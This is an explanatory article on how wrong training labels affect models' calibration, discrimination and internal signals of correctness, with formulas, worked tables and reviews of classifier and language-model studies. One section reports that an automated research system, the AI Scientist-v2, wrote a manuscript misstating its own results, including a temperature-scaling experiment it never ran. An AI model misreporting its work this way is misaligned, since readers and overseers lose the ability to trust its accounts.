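# Does training on wrong labels damage a model's ability to recognize its own mistakes?

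## Recognizing one's own mistakes, and the ways labels go wrong

Most neural networks learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts a medical image classifier's parameters, for instance, until its outputs match the diagnoses attached to thousands of scans. Large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, first learn to predict ordinary text. Their developers then train them on example answers, human judgments about which of two answers is better, and automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. All of these signals can be called labels, and many of them are wrong. Annotators confuse similar diseases, raters prefer fluent false answers to clumsy true ones, and test suites miss bugs.

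Such errors can predictably lower a model's accuracy, but their effect on its ability to recognize its own mistakes is less obvious. Here "recognize" means that something measurable, such as the model's confidence or internal activity, differs between its right and wrong answers, and doesn't imply awareness. Doctors and programmers depend on that difference when they choose which outputs to check. A classifier that errs on one scan in ten is workable if its confidence is low on those scans, but dangerous if it is high.

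No single score captures this ability. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained a small language model for five rounds on its own answers to trivia questions and tested each version on 600 multiple-choice items. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, but a correction that had brought the original model's confidence into line with its accuracy left the final model overconfident by about five percentage points. A standard calibration score barely changed, because the original model's uncorrected confidence already averaged 0.963 and had almost no room to rise. Among the fifth of items on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800.

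### Four abilities that can come apart

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between wet and dry days. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in 80 language models. They found that the correlation between the two was generally low, and close to zero when they inferred confidence from hedging words such as "probably".

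Self-verification is a model's judgment, on request, of whether an answer it has produced is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, found no link between how well models did this and how well their numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The confidence ratings came from 33 models taking a multiple-choice exam, and 20 of those models had also taken a separate test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.00. The two tests used different questions, so the mismatch may partly reflect the subject matter as well as the form of the request.

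A network's activations may also contain information about correctness that its answers don't reflect. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a property from those activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions to verify, half of them invalid. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of this information was also in the model's output scores, since the gap between its scores for YES and NO separated the conclusions at 0.89. Those scores favored YES for every conclusion, but moving the decision threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

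Probes have a clearer advantage where a model holds a false belief. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that use the model's output probabilities. Output probabilities reflect what the model believes, whether or not it is true, so a misconception can receive a high probability. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that the signal probes detect is strongest at the tokens that contain the exact answer.

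Even a well-calibrated probe may be weak at identifying individual mistakes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. But when the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's discrimination fell to about 0.65. It mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it could not, and was much weaker at identifying which answer to a given question was wrong.

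### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Let cᵢ be the confidence attached to answer i, and let yᵢ equal 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group k, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers nₖ:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

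The ideal ECE is zero, but the figure depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used groups of equal width, while many later researchers put the same number of answers in each group, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence (c⁺) than a randomly chosen wrong one (c⁻), with ties counting half:

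AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Temperature is the simplest way to change confidence after training. A network computes a raw score zⱼ, called a logit, for each option j, and converts the scores into probabilities after dividing them by a temperature T:

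pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The highest-scoring option stays the highest, so the answers do not change. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting only the temperature on held-out examples.

The table below applies the measures to ten invented answers to questions with two options each. The model gets seven right.

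| Answer | Right? | Original confidence | Temperature 0.5 | Same confidence for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 5 | no | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 7 | yes | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 8 | yes | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
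| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| **Brier** | | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.210 |

The original confidence is perfectly calibrated, since four of the five answers at 0.80 are right and three of the five at 0.60. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs and ties in 10. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1 and a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.94. This makes the model overconfident but doesn't change the ranking of its answers. Replacing every confidence with 0.70, the model's overall accuracy, keeps calibration perfect but removes the ranking. The Brier score gets worse in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of damage.

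The table uses questions with two options because, with three or more, confidence in the top option also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Changing the temperature can then change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Even so, the two kinds of damage still differ in practice. If wrong labels shifted only a model's temperature, an engineer could largely undo the harm with a small set of trustworthy labels. Lost discrimination is harder to repair because rescaling cannot in general restore the ranking.

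### Three ways to obtain a language model's confidence

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the highest of these. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the probability of the answer's tokens. This works well when only a few answers are allowed. In open-ended questions, the probability of a correct answer is split among its wordings ("Washington", "George Washington"), so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways.

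A second method presents the question again together with the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True" as a share of both permitted replies, a formula that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

c = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

The remaining method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This verbalized confidence requires no access to the model's probabilities, and it is often the only kind available to users of commercial models.

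Modern work on the subject starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. They introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, the largest model separated its right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well, and performance generally improved with model size. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a word-completion task, which suggests that part of the skill was specific to trivia. In a brief test, models trained on human preferences looked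 badly miscalibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 for all three evaluations largely fixed this.

Results since then vary widely. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek. Asking each model in a second request for the probability that its answer was true gave 0.959 for Sonnet and 0.920 for DeepSeek, and made DeepSeek markedly underconfident. The models made only eight and nine errors, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. Rewording the second request moved 4% to 9% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

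Other tests found weaker results. Cacioli's 33 models ranged from 0.498, which is chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 and ECEs from 0.11 to 0.26 in five open models, so the models' confidence ranked their answers fairly well but was poorly calibrated. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found, across ten models and five datasets, that verbalized confidence had essentially no correlation with accuracy until fine-tuning improved it. Taken together, the tests probably show that many current models can evaluate their own answers, but that how well they do so depends heavily on the model, the task and the prompt.

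Researchers also disagree about how the successful models judge their own answers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 leading models. The relation between confidence and performance collapsed once questions on which all the models agreed were removed. On this account, a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small effect in the other direction, in which each of two models was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. If Moran and Whiting are right, a model trained on bad labels could become less accurate while its confidence kept tracking ordinary difficulty and did not respond to the new errors.

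### Patterns of label error

Random errors follow no pattern. In the symmetric version, which researchers often use in experiments, each label has the same chance of being replaced, and every wrong class is equally likely to replace it. With 10 classes and an error rate of 18%, an example has a 2% chance of getting each of the nine wrong labels.

Confusable errors, also called asymmetric or class-conditional errors, replace a class with one it resembles, as when an annotator labels a wolf as a husky. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes them as harder to handle than random errors because a plausible wrong label does not stand out. Real mistakes also depend on the individual example. A blurred scan, for instance, gets more wrong diagnoses than a sharp one. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise.

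Consistent errors come from a rule or a shared bias. An annotation guide may assign a whole species to the wrong genus, or a checker may reject every correct answer written as a fraction. Standard classifications don't list these errors separately. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), for instance, lists symmetric, asymmetric, instance-dependent and open-set noise (where the true class is missing from the permitted labels). Consistent errors overlap with the asymmetric and instance-dependent kinds, but they should have their own name because a network can learn the rule behind them and apply it to new examples, whereas it can fit random errors only by memorizing each one.

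A condition from the theory of noisy labels makes the difference more exact. Let ρ₊(x) be the chance that a truly positive example with features x has its label flipped, and ρ₋(x) the chance for a truly negative one. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) assumes that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 for every x. Under this assumption, a positive label is still more likely for a truly positive example than for a truly negative one, and enough examples can reveal the true class. A rule that mislabels every positive example of a certain kind violates the condition for that kind, and more data labeled by the same rule only reinforces the error.

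### Where wrong labels enter

In an ordinary classifier, a wrong label assigns an example to a specific wrong class, and training raises the probability of that class. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is similar. Developers continue training the model on example answers, and each step makes the tokens of those answers more probable, so the model is trained to imitate wrong answers too. Xie and colleagues point out that this objective pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data. This is good for calibration when the data represent the task well, but when the data contain errors, it pulls the probabilities toward the frequency of those errors.

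In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then shifts the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate scoring model. In both methods, the typical label error is that a rater chose the worse answer.

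In reinforcement learning from verifiers, the model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic checker, such as a test suite or an answer matcher, judges each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that pass more likely. Xi and colleagues note that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and that declining to answer gets the same reward as an error. A faulty checker can pass a wrong attempt or fail a right one. These errors are directly relevant to self-knowledge because they mislabel the model's own answers.

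Training method affects a model's confidence even without label errors. Xie and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data with three methods. Fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning barely changed AUROC (0.809) and lowered ECE to 0.135, while DPO lowered AUROC to 0.785. The data included practice at self-evaluation, which may have helped fine-tuning in particular. Still, anyone who compares a fine-tuned model with a reinforcement-trained one cannot attribute the whole difference to their labels.

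### What a decisive experiment would look like

Cacioli, Meyer, Tao and their colleagues measured self-knowledge in models that were already trained, and did not vary whether the training labels were correct. To establish cause and effect, researchers would start from a dataset with verified labels and corrupt some of the labels themselves, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) does for classifiers. They would then train identical copies of one model on the same examples, in the same order and for the same number of steps. One copy would get clean labels, and the others would get labels with random, confusable or consistent errors at equal rates. Repeating the experiment several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

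The scoring has to use clean labels, because a faulty answer key can make a confident right answer look like overconfidence. It also needs many errors, preferably hundreds, because AUROC is unstable when computed from only eight or nine. Calibrating the model before the experiment begins, as Sumit and colleagues do, would distinguish a shift in temperature from a loss of discrimination.

The clean and corrupted copies will also make different mistakes, which makes their AUROCs harder to compare. If corrupted training adds many blunders that are easy to detect, AUROC could rise even though the model is no better at doubting its old errors. Cacioli found a similar effect when a newer model removed errors instead of adding them. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mostly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had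 got confidently wrong. Confidence hardly fell on the errors that remained. A label-noise experiment should therefore also compare the copies' confidence on questions that both answer wrongly, and check whether an unrelated model's confidence predicts those errors equally well.

Finally, the researchers would measure all four abilities in every copy, using probes trained on clean labels. If stated confidence got worse while the output probabilities still ranked answers well, the damage would be in how the model reports its confidence. If the output probabilities also stopped ranking answers well but a probe still succeeded, the information would have survived inside the network but would not show up in its answers. If the probe also failed, that would be the strongest sign that training had erased the information, though a more powerful probe might still find it.

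## How wrong labels change a classifier's confidence

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to study in classifiers, because researchers can corrupt the training labels at a chosen rate and still score the model against the true ones. Part of the effect follows mathematically from the loss function. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. A model that minimizes this loss on enough data reproduces the frequencies of its training labels, including the errors, as in the fine-tuning of language models.

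### Fitting random errors lowers confidence

Suppose that there are K classes and that random errors replace a share e of the labels, with every wrong class equally likely. Take images that belong to some class with true probability p. Such an image carries the label of that class either because it belongs there and its label is intact, or because it belongs elsewhere and an error happened to land on this class. The two chances add up to the probability q that the model learns:

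q = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) / (K − 1)

With ten classes, 20% of labels wrong and p = 0.95, the first term is 0.76 and the second about 0.001, so q is about 0.76. The model is right on 95% of these images, but its confidence is 76%. It is underconfident by 19 points relative to the true labels, although it is perfectly calibrated to the corrupted ones.

The ranking of the answers survives. Collecting the terms in p gives:

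q = e / (K − 1) + p · (1 − eK / (K − 1))

In the example, the classifier's confidence becomes 0.022 + 0.778p, which rises linearly with the true probability p. The most probable class therefore stays the same, a higher true probability still means higher confidence, and AUROC does not change. This holds as long as the label error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, or 90% for ten classes. Someone who knew the label error rate could solve for p and recover the original confidence. Temperature scaling could only approximate that correction, because it rescales logits, while the distortion is linear in the probabilities.

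### One-way errors change the answers

Errors between easily confused classes can do more damage. Suppose 40% of the examples of class A are labeled B, while all examples of class B are labeled correctly. An image that is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 then gets the label A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the label B with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. The model answers B, which is right 20% of the time. It also answers B for every other image whose probability p of being A is between 50% and 83%, even though A is more likely to be correct, because A is the more likely label only when 0.6p exceeds 0.5.

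The table follows five kinds of image through the same error.

| True chance of A | Confidence after clean training | Answer after corrupted training | Confidence | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | A | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | B | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | B | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | B | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Confidence no longer ranks the images correctly. An image that is almost certainly A gets 0.57, while a toss-up gets 0.70. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because the first image should get much more confidence and the toss-up should get less. If the five kinds of image are equally common, accuracy falls from 80% to 68% and ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. AUROC hides most of this damage, falling only from 0.76 to 0.75, because most of the new errors have the lowest confidence, 0.52.

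### Memorization pushes confidence up

The calculations so far assume that the model treats similar images alike, but large networks can also learn the label of each training image separately. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the labels at random in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a 34-layer network on the result. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, but later it switched to predicting their wrong labels.

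This happens because of the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. For each example, cross-entropy pushes the probability of a class in proportion to the gap between the label, which is 1 or 0, and the current probability. Suppose 20 of 100 images of one class are mislabeled. When the network gives the true class a probability of 0.1, the 80 correct labels push that probability up with a combined force of 80 × 0.9 = 72, and the 20 wrong labels push it down with a force of 20 × 0.1 = 2. Early learning therefore goes in the right direction. At a probability of 0.8, the two forces are equal, since 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8. A network that cannot separate the mislabeled images from the others stops there, at the same confidence that the formula for q gives when the true class is certain.

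A network with enough capacity can keep learning by finding features that set each image apart, and then the forces no longer cancel. Each mislabeled image pushes four times as hard as a correctly labeled one, and the network fits the wrong labels one by one while its confidence in the correct ones rises toward 1. Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a linear classifier when it has nearly as many features as training examples, so the effect isn't limited to deep networks.

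*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, in which a network memorizes one noisy label for every possible input. Its confidence rises to 1 everywhere, so its ECE equals 1 minus its accuracy. When the true classes are certain and 20% of the labels are wrong, this network is overconfident, because it is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 1, and its ECE is 0.20. A network that fits the frequencies of the same labels also has an ECE of 0.20, but it is underconfident, because it is right every time with a confidence of 0.80.

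Real networks are used on new inputs, whose labels they cannot have memorized, so they usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *ProSelfLC* (2022) reports the confidence and accuracy of a small and a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, at three rates of random label errors. Before the networks fitted the wrong labels, their confidence was far below their accuracy. At the end of training, they were overconfident on mislabeled training images and underconfident on correctly labeled ones, and the gap between confidence and accuracy on test images was small.

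Whether wrong labels make a network underconfident or overconfident depends on how easily it can memorize its training data. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, found in theory and in experiments that label errors make networks underconfident, whereas shrinking the dataset makes them overconfident. Small datasets are easier to memorize, so a large network trained for a long time on a small, mislabeled dataset is most likely to end up overconfident, while one trained briefly on many examples should end up underconfident.

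The loss function can also affect confidence. Liu and colleagues added a term that rewards the network for matching its earlier predictions. The term keeps correctly labeled examples influential after the network has learned them and cancels much of the wrong labels' effect on training, so the network keeps predicting the true classes. But it also keeps rewarding the network as its predictions approach certainty. Preventing memorization of wrong labels this way could therefore make a network more accurate but leave it overconfident.

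### A controlled test on a decision model

The most detailed recent experiment is similar to the design at the end of the previous section. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied Laya, a text model with about 395 million parameters. Laya takes a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. The researchers fine-tuned it 19 times on up to 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labeled. They tested each version on another 1,065 examples, whose labels they never changed.

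Four of the runs used the full training set with some labels corrupted. Three had random errors. In the fourth, each corrupted label was replaced with the wrong option that clean models were most likely to choose. For example, questions about logging in were given the label for passwords. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the gap expected if an otherwise well-calibrated model had simply fitted the noisy frequencies. It comes from applying the formula for q to each model's accuracy, assuming three to twelve options per question.

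| Training labels | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, in points | ECE | Gap expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (4 runs) | 86.9% | +6.6 | 7.0% | 0 |
| 10% random errors | 86.7% | −4.6 | 6.4% | about −8 |
| 20% random errors | 83.5% | −12.3 | 13.1% | about −15 |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% | −24.3 | 24.4% | about −28 |
| 20% confusable errors | 79.4% | −7.2 | 8.9% | – |

The models trained on clean labels were overconfident, and every model trained on noisy labels was underconfident. With random errors, the gaps between confidence and accuracy were three or four points smaller than the formula predicts, perhaps because some of the clean models' overconfidence remained. This reversal is not visible in ECE. At 10% random errors, ECE was slightly better than for the clean models and accuracy had barely changed, but confidence had dropped from well above accuracy to below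 it.

Confusable errors produced a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than random errors at the same rate, because they lowered accuracy more, by 7.4 points compared with 3.4. Average confidence was almost the same in the two runs, at about 72% and 71%. This comparison may exaggerate the harm from confusable errors, since Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at how clean models behaved on the test examples.

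They also checked which correct answers the noisy models lost, and found that the first were those on which the clean model had been least confident. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who sends low-confidence answers to a human, because the new mistakes appeared mostly where the clean model's confidence was already low. It doesn't establish that the noisy models' own confidence still ranked answers well, because Khan and Misri measured calibration and accuracy but did not report AUROC.

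Each noisy result comes from a single run. This is a minor concern for the change in calibration, because ECE ranged only from 6.6% to 7.3% across the four clean runs, while the signed gap moved by 11 to 31 points with noisy labels. It is a larger concern for small differences in accuracy. The predictions of two models trained on clean labels differed on 9.5% of the test examples, more than the 8.1% of decisions that changed when 10% of the training labels were randomly wrong.

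A harder problem is how Laya's training software sets the temperature. It holds back a tenth of the training examples to set it, and in the noisy runs those examples also contained wrong labels. If a fifth of the held-back labels are wrong, a perfectly calibrated network that is right 87% of the time will appear to be right only about 70% of the time, and the software will lower the network's confidence to match. The underconfidence could therefore come from training on wrong labels, from fitting the temperature to them, or from both.

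Fitting the temperatures of the same networks on clean labels would show which route is responsible, but the size of the gap does not, because both routes lead toward the same noisy frequencies. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes another way to avoid the problem, which is to estimate the error rates during training and use them to correct the calibration step.

In the same experiment, Khan and Misri also trained on 143 clean examples for 54 passes instead of the usual 4. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, while ECE tripled from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 examples and 20 passes, ECE rose from 5.3% to 13.1%. The longer training probably made the models more overconfident, since the clean models were overconfident at every dataset size. If so, long training on corrupted labels could offset or even reverse the underconfidence in the table. Khan and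 Misri did not test this or measure whether Laya memorized its wrong labels.

Their results also cover only one model and synthetic text, with training and test examples from the same source. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, so some of the "clean" labels are doubtful.

### A manuscript that reported overconfidence

An AI system reached the opposite conclusion, that label errors lead to overconfident predictions. The AI Scientist-v2, built by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers without human editing. One of its manuscripts described training an 18-layer network on three image datasets with 10% to 50% of the labels wrong. The team submitted this manuscript and two others to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, where one of the others, on a different topic, scored well enough for acceptance.

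The manuscript's evidence cannot support that conclusion because it relied on ECE, which ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. Reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, would have shown which. The system produced some during its experiments but left them out of the paper. One workshop reviewer struggled to see any connection between the claim of overconfidence and the results, and both published reviews recommended clear rejection.

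Yamada and colleagues found further errors when they checked the manuscript against the code:

- The text gave a peak ECE of 0.35 where the plot showed 0.23 or 0.24.
- It described 100 passes through the data, but the code ran 20 or 30.
- It reported that temperature scaling gave limited improvements, although the system had written the code for temperature scaling and never run it.

The ECE calculation was correct, but its results are evidence against the manuscript's conclusion. In the code for confusable errors, a share of each class received the label of the next class in the list. ECE rose with the error rate up to 40% and then fell. A network whose confidence matched the label frequencies would produce this pattern. At 40% errors, it would still classify correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.6. At 50%, the true class and the next would be equally likely, so accuracy would drop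 to about half, matching the confidence. If the network had memorized its labels, ECE would have kept rising with the error rate. The plot therefore fits underconfidence at least as well as overconfidence, though only the missing diagrams could show which occurred.

Even if the networks in that manuscript were overconfident, the result would not contradict Khan and Misri. Laya started from a pretrained model, made four passes through its data and had its temperature adjusted afterwards. An image network that trains from scratch for longer, without that adjustment, has more opportunity to memorize. A later paper on the project, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), lists faulty implementations, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. The system dates from early 2025, so these failures are a poor guide to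 what AI can do now.

For random errors, the better evidence suggests that networks that have not memorized much are underconfident. The theory predicts this, and both Zhao and colleagues and Khan and Misri found it in their experiments.

### Mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

Low confidence has two common causes. An image may belong to one of the classifier's classes but be hard to classify, or it may belong to none of them, as when an animal classifier receives a photograph of a shoe. Out-of-distribution detectors flag images of the second kind, and many rely on the classifier's confidence.

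In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 396 image classifiers. They built the classifiers from three types of network and trained each on clean labels, labels with real errors from human annotators or web scraping, or labels with artificial errors at matching rates. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. When 9% of the labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%.

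The researchers then separated the familiar images that a classifier got right from those it got wrong. Plain confidence distinguished correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones well, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing misclassified images from unfamiliar ones, with a median AUROC of about 0.5 regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 0.6 on the second task. A classifier that makes more mistakes therefore produces more familiar images that are hard to tell from unfamiliar ones, which is a large part of why wrong labels make unfamiliar images harder to detect.

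If mistakes resemble unfamiliar images and correct answers do not, confidence must still be lower on many of the mistakes, so the model keeps some ability to recognize them. But an engineer who sees a low score cannot tell whether the model needs better labels for its existing classes or a new class.

Different kinds of label errors at the same rate left classifiers about equally accurate but affected the detectors differently. Uniform random errors harmed the detectors most. In an example with clothing photographs, these errors lowered the classifiers' scores on all familiar images and left little spread in the scores. Real errors cluster in certain classes and in ambiguous images, so a network can learn to be less confident in those cases and stay confident elsewhere.

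The earlier claim that random errors preserve ranking assumes unlimited data. Under that assumption, the formula for q compresses confidence into a narrower range without changing its order. With a limited dataset, a network's estimates are imprecise, and the same imprecision reorders more images when their scores are closer together.

Stopping training early, at peak accuracy on a clean validation set, helped almost all the detectors. Fitting a temperature on familiar images was slightly harmful. The most robust detectors measured the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images. This suggests that a network's internal features can remain useful after its output confidence has become less reliable.

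Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, asked whether existing training methods for noisy labels would solve the problem. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepted as familiar when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. When the detector used only the classifier's confidence, this share rose from 56% with clean labels to 76% when half of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random.

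Noise-resistant training helped against those random errors. The best such method missed 31% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 50% for the best detector without it. On human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, the best noise-resistant method did worse than the best ordinary detector, missing 35% compared with 31%. Correcting a classifier's predicted probabilities doesn't necessarily repair the internal features that the better detectors depend on.

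Al Azad and Ibrahim's own method, NOODLE, separates the features into a part that follows the shared structure of the classes and a remainder, and penalizes the remainder during training. With NOODLE, 27% of the unfamiliar images were still accepted as familiar when the label errors were random, and 28% when they were human. The main experiments compare unfamiliar images with all familiar ones, whether or not the model classified them correctly, so they don't show whether NOODLE can tell an unfamiliar image from a misclassified familiar one.

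### Softening labels on purpose

Engineers sometimes introduce a form of label error deliberately. Ordinary training gives the labeled class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the target and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target for the labeled class = 1 − β + β / K

target for every other class = β / K

With ten classes and β = 0.1, smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for an example's own label and 0.01 for each other class. Random errors at a rate of 9% would produce the same targets on average. With K classes, smoothing matches random errors at a rate of β(K − 1)/K. But each example's own label remains its most probable answer under smoothing, so smoothing has the softening effect of random errors without adding false labels for the model to memorize.

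Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied label smoothing to language models, whose classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary. They had observed that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them overconfident. They fine-tuned three models on three datasets, with and without smoothing at β = 0.1, and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

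Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. On MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, smoothing lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of the datasets from 0.050 to 0.012, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the same data from 0.341 to 0.020. Huang and colleagues did not corrupt any labels, so they tested smoothing as a remedy for ordinary overconfidence. They also did not measure discrimination.

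Smoothing helped less in Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and a small internal representation, which limits how much probability a model can put on one token and so leaves less overconfidence for smoothing to remove.

The same limit applies to a classifier that has already fitted random errors. In the ten-class example, 20% errors lowered a justified confidence of 0.95 to 0.76, and smoothing at β = 0.1 would lower it further, to about 0.69. Smoothing is more likely to help a network that has started to memorize its labels, so an engineer needs to know whether confidence is above or below accuracy before using smoothing.

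## What a network still encodes after fitting wrong labels

Once a network has memorized its wrong labels, its output gives little sign of the errors. Training may have erased the information that would expose them, or that information may survive in earlier layers without reaching the output. Among the detectors of unfamiliar images, those that used internal features withstood label errors best, which hints at the second possibility. The difference matters for repair because an engineer can read surviving information with a probe or use it to clean the data, but can recover erased information only through new training.

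### Correct answers in the hidden layers

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for correct answers inside image classifiers that had memorized random labels. They built a probe for each hidden layer. For every class, the probe finds the main directions in which the layer's activations vary among training images with that label. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's activations. The probe uses only the corrupted labels that the network was trained on.

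With 72% of the labels wrong in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network classified 34% of test images correctly, while probes on its later layers exceeded 80%. On a set of clothing pictures, the network scored 25% and the probe about 75%. Across eight combinations of network and dataset at four error rates, the probe on the best layer beat the network in all but one case, where the two were almost equal. The best layer was chosen by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates the probe's results.

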